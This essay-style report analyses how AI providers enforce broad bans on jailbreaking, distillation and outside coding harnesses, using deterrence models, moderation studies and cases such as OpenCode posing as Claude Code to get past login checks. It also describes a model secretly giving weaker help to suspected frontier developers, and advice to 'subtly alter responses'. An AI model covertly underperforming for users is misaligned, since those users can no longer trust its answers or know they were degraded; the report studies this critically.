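Selective enforcement is worth $300,000 more than the written exemption because most of the researchers test without a promise. The exemption becomes the better choice once fewer than 55% of them are willing to do that. If a widely reported ban cut the share to 40%, selective enforcement would be worth only $200,000, while the exemption would still be worth $500,000. With the share still at 70%, the exemption would also be better if each researcher's findings were worth more than $15,000, or if vetting applicants cut the harm from impostors from $400,000 to $50,000 and cost less than $50,000.

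Actual policies mix these options. OpenAI grants "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners after considering their identity, proposed use, safeguards and commitments. Each approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions, so the company gives up little freedom and lets in few impostors. However, these approvals give no certainty to researchers who don't apply or whose applications fail.

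The model also includes only the provider's gains and losses. Published research on a chatbot's flaws also helps customers, competitors and regulators. In the invented case, uncertainty deters 60 researchers. If each one's work were worth more than $5,000 to people other than the provider, the exemption would be better for society as a whole, even though selective enforcement would still be better for the provider.

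### Whether the ambiguity is intended

All of these explanations predict that some violations will go unpunished, so selective enforcement alone doesn't prove that a provider planned the ambiguity. The breadth of the ban is probably deliberate. Whoever wrote "unsolicited safety testing" must have thought about testers, and Anthropic's phrase "without prior authorization" shows that it considered granting permission. There is much weaker evidence that either company wants a gap between its ban and its enforcement.

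A gap between a broad ban and its enforcement can open without anyone planning it. At Fox, two departments pursued different goals, and an outsider who saw only the removal and return of the video might have thought the result was deliberate. An AI company's lawyers may similarly prefer broad terms while its safety researchers welcome outside findings and its reviewers work through their queue. The "strategies" in Dan-Cohen's 1984 article need not be deliberate either, and Dan-Cohen offers the theory as an illuminating interpretation that evidence can't prove. Anyone who applies it to AI providers can show that the providers' conduct resembles separate messaging, but would need other evidence to show that the providers intended it.

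But providers have less of an excuse than copyright owners do. Wu blames the breadth of copyright law on political failure, since media companies are better organized than fans. According to Slate, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig asked why anyone should accept tolerated use when legislators could make harmless uses legal, and Wu answered that the American political system couldn't manage such a reform. An AI provider doesn't need a legislature to change its own contract, so a gap that persists for years after researchers have complained about it looks more like a choice, even if nobody intended it at first.

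The providers' own statements support the more ordinary explanations. In these policies and announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic cite unknown risks, learning from experience and the need to protect users. Neither gives as a reason that uncertainty produces free tests or keeps abusers guessing, but companies are unlikely to advertise such motives, so their silence proves little. However, Anthropic has at least once removed ambiguity, which a company that valued confusion for its own sake would not have done. Its old rules on law enforcement contained so many exceptions that users sometimes couldn't tell what was permitted, and in 2025 it rewrote them more plainly without changing what they allowed.

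The argument that a provider keeps its ban broad for strategic reasons would be much stronger if internal records showed that it had considered a clear exception for researchers and rejected it because the uncertainty was useful. If the records showed that it rejected the exception because staff couldn't tell researchers from impostors, that would suggest the ban stayed broad because the exception was too hard to administer.

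## How uncertain enforcement changes what users do

Whatever a provider's reasons for keeping its ban broad, users have to act without knowing how it will treat them. Economists often describe such decisions with a deterrence condition, under which a person breaks a rule when

*b* > *p* × *L*

Here *b* is the benefit of breaking the rule, *p* is the chance of punishment as the person sees it, and *L* is the loss that person would suffer if punished. Because the decision depends on the believed chance rather than the true one, a researcher may give up a test that the provider would have ignored. The researchers who would test without a promise, whose share mattered greatly in the earlier model of the provider's choice, are those for whom *b* is greater than *p* × *L*.

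### A researcher and a misuser under the same ban

A hypothetical researcher wants to jailbreak a chatbot for a paper worth $2,000 to them. Their other projects depend on the same account, and losing it would cost them $50,000. They estimate a 5% chance of a ban, which makes the expected loss $2,500, so they drop the paper.

A misuser hopes to make $200 from a fraud with the chatbot's help, using a disposable account worth $20. The misuser thinks a ban is 50% likely, so the expected loss is $10. The misuser therefore goes ahead, despite thinking punishment is ten times as likely as the researcher does.

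The misuser's decision is also much harder to change. Even a certain ban would cost them only $20. If the chance of a ban were 50%, the account would have to be worth more than $400 for the threat of losing it to deter them. The researcher would go ahead if they thought the chance of a ban was below 4%, so a reassuring sentence from the provider might be enough to persuade them.

Uncertain enforcement can therefore deter the people with the most to lose and fail to deter those the ban was meant for. This depends on replacement accounts being easy to get. If a provider tied each account to a verified identity and could recognize returning users, a ban would be a much greater loss to the misuser. The example also leaves out penalties other than the ban, although someone committing fraud may fear the police. It also leaves out the possibility that the researcher could reduce the stakes by testing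 from a separate account, which would work only if the provider didn't link the two accounts and close both.

Ambiguity affects this result less than it may seem. A researcher who thinks the chance of a ban is either 1% or 9%, with equal odds, expects to lose the same $2,500 as one who is sure it is 5%. Vague enforcement deters a researcher more than clear enforcement only if it raises their estimate of *p* or if they dislike risk for its own sake. Both seem likely for a cautious student who has read a contract that forbids all jailbreaking and has no other evidence. But vagueness can also lower the estimate, because someone who sees well-known jailbreakers keep their accounts may conclude that nobody enforces the rule.

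### Complying too much or too little

Researchers can often do part of a project, for example by sending fewer prompts or avoiding the most dangerous subjects. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models choices of this kind, as does *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). In the 1985 model, a person chooses how much to do of something that benefits them but harms others. A railroad that runs more trains, for instance, increases the risk that sparks will set fire to nearby fields. A court punishes anyone who exceeds a legal limit, but when people choose, they know only how likely each level of activity is to exceed it.

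This uncertainty has two opposite effects. Offenders may escape punishment, which encourages people to undercomply. But complying a little more also reduces the chance of having to pay anything, which encourages people to overcomply. If the court makes offenders pay for all the harm they cause, either effect can be stronger. Calfee and Craswell describe a plausible case in which people are quite likely to overcomply even though the court is equally likely to err in either direction. If offenders pay only for the harm beyond the legal limit, a slight violation costs almost nothing. People then have no reason to overcomply, and the model predicts only undercompliance.

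An account ban is closest to another case in the paper, a fixed penalty that is the same for slight and serious violations. Let *K* be the penalty, *f* the increase in the chance of punishment from one more unit of activity, and *h* the harm that this unit does to others. At the level of activity that is best for society, one more unit benefits the person exactly as much as it harms everyone else. A person at that level will cut back further, and so overcomply, if

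*K* × *f* > *h*

They will do too much if *K* × *f* is smaller than *h*.

Suppose a researcher studying a chatbot could send another 100 jailbreak prompts, which would add $300 to the value of the study and cost other people $50, mostly in reviewers' time. Society would gain from these prompts. But if they raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, a researcher with $50,000 at stake expects to lose $500 and would not send them. A user who risks only a $20 account expects to lose 20 cents and would send any prompts worth more than that to them, regardless of the harm to others.

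Even researchers who go ahead may therefore produce narrower studies. The prompts most likely to cause a ban are about dangerous subjects, where the public most needs to know whether the safeguards work. If researchers can choose only whether to jailbreak at all, the total chance of punishment matters again, as it did for the researcher with the $2,000 paper.

Calfee and Craswell propose adjusting the penalty or moving the stated limit. A provider could do the first by starting with a warning, which would reduce the penalty for slight violations and so reduce overcompliance, but would also give abusers a free attempt. It could do the second by permitting some tests in writing. In their model, however, people are neutral toward risk, know the odds, and all gain and cause harm in the same way. Chatbot users differ far more, and a provider can't set the size of its penalty as a court sets a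 fine, because the same ban can cost one user $50,000 and another $20.

Uncertainty can also harm people whose behavior hardly changes. In *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov argue that a company facing less certain rules may change its compliance efforts only slightly, yet still be worse off because the regulator is more likely to disapprove. They see this as a reason large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them. Researchers might likewise prefer written permission to test three named subjects over a general tolerance that could end at any time.

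### Announcing where enforcement will fall

A provider with too few reviewers to check everything could tell users what it watches most closely. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) studies a similar choice in schools, where a test can cover only part of a subject. Announcing which part gives students a strong incentive to learn it and little incentive to learn the rest, while keeping it secret gives them a weaker incentive to learn the whole subject. The paper concludes that the best choice depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. When students find learning hard, it recommends announcing exactly what the test requires, because the weaker incentive might not get them to study at all.

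The same reasoning applies to a provider that forbids jailbreaking in ten subject areas but can watch only one closely enough to catch everyone. Suppose jailbreaking in each area is worth $200 to a user, who decides about each area separately. If the provider keeps secret which area it watches, the user sees a 10% chance of a ban in every area.

| Cost of losing the account | Areas avoided if the choice is secret | Areas avoided if it is announced |
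|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $50,000 | 10 | 1 |

Secrecy prevents more violations than an announcement when the account is worth more than $2,000, an announcement prevents more between $200 and $2,000, and neither has any effect below $200. If the provider's only aim is to prevent jailbreaks, secrecy works extremely well on the user with $50,000 at stake. But that user may be a researcher whose tests the provider wants, and an announcement would leave nine areas open for testing. However, abusers with moderately valuable accounts would also learn which nine areas were safe. Providers already reveal some of this information. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, for example, showed which seven areas of misuse its investigators had pursued.

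*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) examines whether police should concentrate on an arbitrary group of people. In its example, half of a town's 100 residents would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of escaping, so all 50 potential criminals offend. Half the residents have brown eyes and half have blue, and eye color is unrelated to crime. If the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed resident and nobody else, the brown-eyed residents all obey the law. Only the 25 potential criminals with blue eyes offend, and the crime rate falls from one half to one quarter.

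A crackdown helps only if the police announce it in advance and people cannot leave the targeted group. It also helps only if a small increase in policing deters few people while a large one deters many. In the example, nothing short of certainty deters anyone, so the police waste their effort by spreading it evenly. If each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, treating everyone alike works best. Eeckhout and colleagues also show that police never need more than two levels of intensity. The lower level is zero in Lazear's scheme, but it need not be, and a little monitoring outside the crackdown often gives better results.

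They applied the theory to speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announced some radar checks by highway section and six-hour period. The announcements raised a driver's chance of passing an active radar at least fourteenfold, from between 1% and 2% to between 20% and 24%. The share of drivers who sped fell by only about 2% to 16%, depending on the highway and the statistical model, after adjustment for factors such as traffic and the day of the week. On one highway, where about 3% of drivers normally sped, the largest of these estimates means that roughly one driver in 200 slowed down.

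Belgian drivers couldn't easily avoid the radar, since the alternative was a slow country road or a wait of up to several hours, but a chatbot misuser can wait out a crackdown, open another account or switch to another company's model. A researcher who has promised to study a particular chatbot has fewer options. If a provider announced a month of strict enforcement, the researcher would probably again be the one who stopped. The provider might also find it hard to convince a European regulator that an arbitrary crackdown was "objective", as the Digital Services Act requires.

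The theory doesn't cover sudden action without notice, such as Reddit's closure of the ChatGPT jailbreaking forum, because nobody could have changed their behavior in time. People who heard about the closure afterward may have raised their estimate of *p*. An experiment on Twitter partly addresses how long such an increase lasts.

### Experiments with warnings

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues tested whether the threat of suspension reduces hate speech. In the summer of 2020, they saved the follower lists of Twitter accounts that seemed likely to be suspended. Twitter then suspended some of these accounts. The experiment used 27 of the suspended accounts and 4,327 of their followers who had recently used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. The researchers randomly assigned these followers to a control group or to receive one of six public warnings. Each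 warning mentioned the suspended account and told the follower that hateful language could get them suspended too.

Hateful tweets made up about 7% of the average participant's tweets before the experiment. A single warning cut this by 0.7 percentage points, or about a tenth, over the following week. The researchers found no lasting effect. They sent the warnings from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. A warning from Twitter itself might have had more influence or provoked a backlash.

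The two warnings that stressed what users would lose if suspended seemed to work least well, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of either from zero. These warnings should have worked especially well if fear of losing the account explained the change. A message written to seem legitimate worked best, although the differences between messages were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language.

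They had also predicted that users with more invested in their accounts would respond more strongly and anonymous users less, but they found no evidence of either. This counts against the invented cases of the researcher and the misuser, in which behavior depends almost entirely on the value of the account. It doesn't refute them, because few people would lose anything like $50,000 with a Twitter account, and follower counts are a crude measure of what an account is worth to its owner. But it is a good reason not to assume that real users calculate what they stand to lose.

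A warning can also come before the violation. Yildirim and colleagues cite Twitter's test of a prompt that asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply. About 34% of those who saw it reviewed the reply or decided not to send it. A chatbot provider could show a similar prompt when a classifier flags a request, before recording a violation against the user.

### Explanations after a removal

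People who are warned that they risk punishment may still not know what they did wrong. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% didn't understand the reason for it, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and be willing to post again. The survey can't show that the explanations caused this, since communities that explain their decisions may be better run in other ways.

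*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining why posts were removed often taught users a community's norms. A smaller study, described by the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business, followed about 10,000 users in 40 Reddit communities. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and write posts that others rated more highly, and the association was stronger when moderators gave a reason. Neither study was an experiment, but *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used methods designed to isolate cause and effect in the debating forum ChangeMyView. It found that deleting a comment reduced its writer's rule-breaking in the short term, but found no evidence of broader improvement.

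Users' responses may also depend on who the moderator is. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They classed users who posted much less afterward as withdrawing, those whom moderators kept having to act against as resisting, and the rest as complying. Users complied most and withdrew least after a bot's message. They withdrew most after a message from an account shared by a moderation team, the closest of the three types of sender to an unsigned email from a provider's safety department. But bots may handle more of the simple violations, such as formatting errors, which users can easily correct. In the same study, detailed explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious.

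### What carries over to chatbots

Reddit users can learn from how others are moderated. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, compared similar users of two large communities and found that those who had seen explanations of why other people's posts were removed went on to post more. Chatbot conversations are private, so users don't see the refusals and warnings that others receive. They have to learn the real limits from their own experience and from what others choose to publish.

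Such reports can make bans seem more or less common than they are. People who have lost valuable accounts have good reason to complain in public, so someone who reads mostly complaints may think bans are common. On a jailbreaking forum, people share their successes, and those the provider has banned may stop posting. In a survey of Reddit users whose posts had been removed, Jhaver and colleagues found that those who received no notice made up their own theories of how moderation worked, which made their attitudes more negative. Chatbot users probably do the same, especially since they can't tell from a refusal whether they have broken a rule or just triggered an oversensitive filter.

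Explanations are less certain to help with jailbreaking than with Reddit posts, because telling users why a classifier blocked a request helps honest users avoid the problem next time but can also help abusers get past the classifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that even on Reddit, it isn't clear whether people who keep posting after an explanation have accepted the rules or found a way around them. A provider can reduce this risk by naming the rule without revealing which words triggered the block.

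In the Twitter experiment, any fall in hateful language counted as an improvement, but a fall in jailbreaking could mean less abuse, less useful testing, or both. A provider could find out which by randomly assigning accounts flagged for low-risk jailbreaks to receive an ordinary refusal, a warning, or a warning that explains how to request permission for research. It would need to count the flaws users reported and the replacement accounts they opened, as well as any later jailbreaks.

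## Rules against rival models and outside tools

Most jailbreakers cost a provider little. But a company that trains a competing model on the provider's answers may take customers from it, and a subscriber who runs automated work all night on a flat monthly plan may use more computing power than they pay for. Providers have at times tolerated both practices. Anthropic has since stopped tolerating much of this, sometimes without warning.

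### Clauses against competing models

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate its answers. The technique is ordinary. The AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. Providers object when outsiders distill their models to compete with them.

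VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* quotes Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service", including by training competing models. The clause covers much more than distillation, so an engineer who asks Claude to debug the software that trains a rival chatbot may breach it without training anything on Claude's answers. It also restricts more customers as Anthropic adds products. Once Anthropic began selling its own coding tool, Claude Code, every company whose coding tool ran on Claude arguably had a competing product.

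Henderson and Lemley point out that several AI companies give users whatever rights exist in a model's outputs but forbid them to use those outputs to compete. The same companies trained their own models on other people's content, mostly without permission. Courts might not enforce such clauses, and a contract binds only those who accept it. If a user posts a chatbot's answers online, a rival can collect them there without agreeing to the terms.

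In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca, a compact model that Henderson and Lemley use as an example, for less than $600. They used distillation, training Meta's Llama on about 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. OpenAI's terms forbade using its service to develop competing models, and the researchers gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic use.

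OpenAI didn't sue the researchers. It had little reason to, since they had already ruled out commercial use of their model, which would have hurt OpenAI most, and the model took few customers from it. Such work later became routine. Toner told the senators that academics commonly distill the big companies' models and that people largely regard this as legitimate, within limits. Providers don't have to share that opinion, though.

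### OpenAI's loss of access to Claude

According to Crouse (2025), *Claude API Controversy*, it was announced on August 1, 2025 that Anthropic had revoked the access of OpenAI, a direct competitor, to the Claude API, which lets other software send requests to the model. The Decoder, citing Wired, reported in *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5.

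OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard" and called Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude disappointing, since OpenAI's own API remained open to Anthropic. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes her reply and reports that Anthropic would still allow OpenAI API access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

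The exception seems to cover much of what OpenAI had been doing. For example, a safety evaluation might show OpenAI that Claude handles questions about self-harm better than its own model does. If OpenAI then improves its model to match, it has used Claude to build a better competing product. Anthropic can see the prompts but not what OpenAI does with the results, so it would struggle to separate the two uses. It also promised the exception only for OpenAI, so a small developer running the same comparison couldn't rely on it.

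The spokesperson said it was "no surprise" that OpenAI's staff used Claude Code. Anthropic may have known about this for some time, or the spokesperson may only have meant that the tool was popular. There is better evidence that enforcement changed in the case of xAI, now SpaceXSI, whose staff used Claude through the code editor Cursor. In January 2026, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told them that Claude had stopped responding in Cursor. He wrote that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy" that Anthropic was enforcing for all its major competitors. Anthropic had invoked its ban on building competing products against OpenAI five months earlier, so the change was presumably that it now enforced the ban more widely.

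### The accusation against six Chinese companies

A provider can cut off a competitor that uses accounts in its own name, but one that hides its identity is much harder to stop. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) names the three as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and reports that the White House took up the complaint in April.

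On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accused all six of extracting billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation a legitimate research technique, but objected to the scale and purpose of the companies' campaigns and to how they gained access to the models. The companies allegedly used a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route whenever a provider blocked one.

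The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. In July the ministry had already alleged that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

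The ministry's defense of distillation doesn't address the charge about access. The agencies had already accepted that the technique can be legitimate, and Chinese developers release many of their models openly, so an American company can often distill one without a false account. But Chen and Li also complain that the advisory contained no evidence, and some of its details are wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek gathered data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it used, and those came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. It did publish later versions of V3, so the agencies may be wrong only about the dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away under a permissive license.

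In November, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job notices and other documents gave the general claim better support. The story, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), reports that the documents show Chinese organizations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is strong evidence that the practice is common, but it doesn't establish how much each of the six companies took or how much their models benefited.

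### Coding tools that ran on subscriptions

Anthropic sells Claude to individuals for a flat monthly price and to developers by the amount of text they process. Some programmers got the kind of use sold to developers at the flat price by using a harness, software that directs a model through a long task step by step. OpenCode, a free alternative to Claude Code, could log in with a user's subscription and identify itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. An agent could then write, test and repair code overnight. Anthropic's top plan cost $200 a month, and one user on the forum Hacker News estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices.

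On January 9, 2026, at about 02:20 UTC, Claude logins stopped working in third-party tools, including OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and OpenClaw. According to the developer's account in *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Anthropic gave no advance notice and no way to migrate, and users saw just an error message stating that the login was authorized only for Claude Code. Anthropic's abuse filters also banned some users' accounts by mistake.

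Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at Anthropic, said the company had tightened its safeguards against software posing as Claude Code. Shihipar said such software caused bugs and unusual patterns of use that Anthropic couldn't diagnose, and VentureBeat adds that users often blamed the model for these problems. Shihipar did not give cost as the main reason, but many developers assumed it was. According to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non official Claude API connections* (2026), Anthropic lifted all the mistaken bans it knew of, invited the makers of outside tools to get in touch, and planned to clarify the policy on the login screen. The planned clarification suggests that some subscribers could have approved a login through an outside tool without realizing the rules forbade it.

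Programmers disagreed about the block. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called it "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or billed their owners at API prices. Some subscribers canceled. OpenCode's developers quickly launched their own $200 plan, which reportedly used Anthropic's business API. They also worked with OpenAI so that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode instead.

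Anthropic changed its position twice more that spring. From April 5, subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw and other outside tools, so users had to buy extra usage or pay API prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that the company cited unsustainable demand and gave subscribers a one-time credit worth a month's fee. On May 13, Anthropic announced that paid plans would support outside tools again, but with a separate monthly credit. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that outside tools would stop drawing on ordinary subscription usage on June 15. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes OpenAI using the new limits to attract heavy users to Codex, its coding agent.

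By April, Anthropic was giving a commercial reason, and in May it announced a price, in the form of a separate credit, rather than a ban. Cost therefore explains the episode more convincingly than bugs do, since a separate credit would not fix bugs. The timing also fits, because Claude Code had become hugely popular in December 2025 and early January, and each subscriber's overnight agents were competing with many more customers for the same computers.

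### The covert limits on Claude Fable 5

Users saw an error message when Anthropic blocked OpenCode, but they were not supposed to notice a restriction in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and safety, that Fable would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development". Large language models (LLMs) are the models behind chatbots, and Anthropic's examples of this work included building training systems and designing specialized chips.

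Fable's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity openly passed requests to a weaker model. The new ones let Fable answer but reduced the quality of its help. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which lists three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

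An average like that can hide a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organizations made up 0.1% of the total, sent an average amount of traffic each, and received all the weakened answers, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may well be. The estimate also doesn't measure how many of the requests were actually about frontier development, and customers couldn't report mistakes they had no way to see.

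Anthropic gave a safety reason for restricting this work. In its *System Card* (2026), as later revised, the company worries about speeding up other developers whose models pose similar risks but may lack similar safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe the danger is. It adds that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and that technical enforcement avoids helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". The document also has a section on "competitive use safeguards", a name that suggests a business motive too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, suspected a little of both motives and considered either legitimate, but called the secrecy a serious mistake.

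Anthropic kept the safeguard secret so that it could launch sooner, according to the company's developer account. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken longer. An invisible safeguard could be narrower, which allowed a quick launch with very few false alarms.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhanded way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought Anthropic's "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared for research that applies AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Goldman (2026) collected these reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, along with the company's reply: "We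 made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize".

Anthropic made the limits visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its promise to send flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 model and let users see this "every time it happens". Developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the new safeguards.

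This addressed the complaint about deception but not the one about power. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, had objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Willison also wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. Neyshabur's worry is now easier to check, because a cancer researcher whose request triggers the safeguard will know that it did.

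Covert limits can't deter a rival who doesn't know when they apply, although they do make breaking the contract less useful. They also give everyone doing related work a reason to distrust the model's answers, including the great majority whose requests never trigger them. A researcher whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad, the model made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the advice.

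Even so, three months later the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspected malicious distillation. The Next Web reports that the agencies also suggested informing legitimate researchers, and warns that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers with no way to know it. The agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of answers and detecting such countermeasures, which a graduate student who triggered the same safeguard would probably lack.

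### The hold-up problem

Economists use "hold-up" to mean the risk that, after one party makes an investment worth much less outside a particular relationship, the other party will demand better terms. Suppose a supplier builds a factory next to its only customer. Once the factory is built, the customer can demand a lower price, because the supplier has already spent the money and has nobody else nearby to sell to. A long-term contract can protect the supplier, but people who rely on an AI provider not enforcing a rule have no contract that permits what they are doing.

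Let *C* be the cost of building a tool on a tolerated use, *V* its value if access continues, *A* its value if it has to move to another provider, and *s* the chance that the provider closes access soon after the developer finishes. A developer who is neutral toward risk will build the tool if

(1 − *s*)*V* + *sA* > *C*

A hypothetical tool costs $30,000 to build and is worth $50,000 with access to Claude but only $10,000 without it. The developer will build it if they think the chance of losing access is below 50%. If the tool would still be worth $28,000 with another company's model, they will build it even with a 90% chance of losing access to Claude.

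Anthropic could also keep access open and charge for it. Once the tool in the first case exists, the developer would pay up to $40,000 rather than lose access, because the $30,000 has already been spent. Paying the full $40,000 would leave them $20,000 worse off than if they had never started. A developer who foresaw this wouldn't build the tool, even though it would have been worth $20,000 more than it cost.

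OpenCode fits part of this description. Garry's List, a site sharply critical of Anthropic, counted 460 contributors and 720 releases. But the developers could redirect much of that work to OpenAI's models almost at once, so the tool kept most of its value without Anthropic's. OpenAI's eagerness to take them in also limited what Anthropic could demand. And since OpenCode had posed as Claude Code to get access, its developers had good reason to expect a block. Subscribers who had arranged their working days around the tool may have had less reason to expect one.

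Hold-up also requires the provider to profit from the investment, not just stop losing money on it. The $1,000 of usage on a $200 plan doesn't show whether Anthropic was losing money, because $1,000 is what Anthropic would have charged, not what the computing cost it. OpenClaw's creator, who had by then left for OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then locking out the open one. TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third party AI agents* reports that the company had not addressed this accusation directly. If the accusation is true, Anthropic gained from outsiders' work without paying for it, which is close to a textbook case of hold-up.

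Cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude gave Anthropic little leverage, because OpenAI had its own models and depended on Claude for very little. Windsurf, a coding tool, was more vulnerable. In June 2025 Anthropic gave it less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all the Claude capacity Windsurf bought directly. Windsurf had to stop offering Claude to free users and ask others to supply their own API keys, and it did not regain direct access for paying users until weeks later. Windsurf was an ordinary customer, not a tolerated rule-breaker, so even permission to use a model gives limited protection if it doesn't include a promise of supply.

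Once Moonshot has distilled Claude by training a model on its answers, that model will still work even if Anthropic closes every account involved. A provider therefore gains much more by interfering before the training is finished, which helps explain the appeal of altering answers. But hidden limits are particularly harmful to developers building on the provider's model. A developer who is refused can move to a competitor that day, as many OpenCode users did, but one who unknowingly receives weakened answers may spend months more on a project the provider has already decided not to support.

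## What ambiguity does to independent research

A developer who loses access to Claude can often rebuild on another company's model, but a researcher studying Claude itself has no substitute. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful or useful activity because they fear punishment. This is hard to measure in research because abandoned studies are not published. For AI, the evidence is mostly researchers' own accounts. Software security has better numbers because outsiders have been looking for flaws in companies' products for much longer.

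### Seven companies in early 2024

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compares how seven AI companies treated outside testers. It covers whether each company's main system had a public API, whether outsiders could see more than its final outputs, and whether the company ran a researcher access program or a bug bounty. It also covers legal protection for testers and three signs of fair enforcement: a description of the process, reasons for individual decisions, and a way to appeal.

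| Company (system) | Protection for testers | Described its enforcement | Gave users reasons | Appeals process | Known suspensions of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4) | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | None | No | In general terms | No | None reported |
| Anthropic (Claude 2) | Security research only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
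| Inflection (Inflection-1) | None | No | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Security research only | No | No | No | None reported |
| Midjourney (Midjourney v6) | None | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere (Command) | Stress tests allowed if testers report harmful outputs | No | No | No | None reported |

None of the seven providers fully protected outside testing. Anthropic and Meta kept sole discretion over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so even a security researcher couldn't count on their protection. A single sentence in Cohere's usage policy allowed adversarial attacks, so a provider can evidently grant such permission, although Cohere had far fewer users to worry about than OpenAI did.

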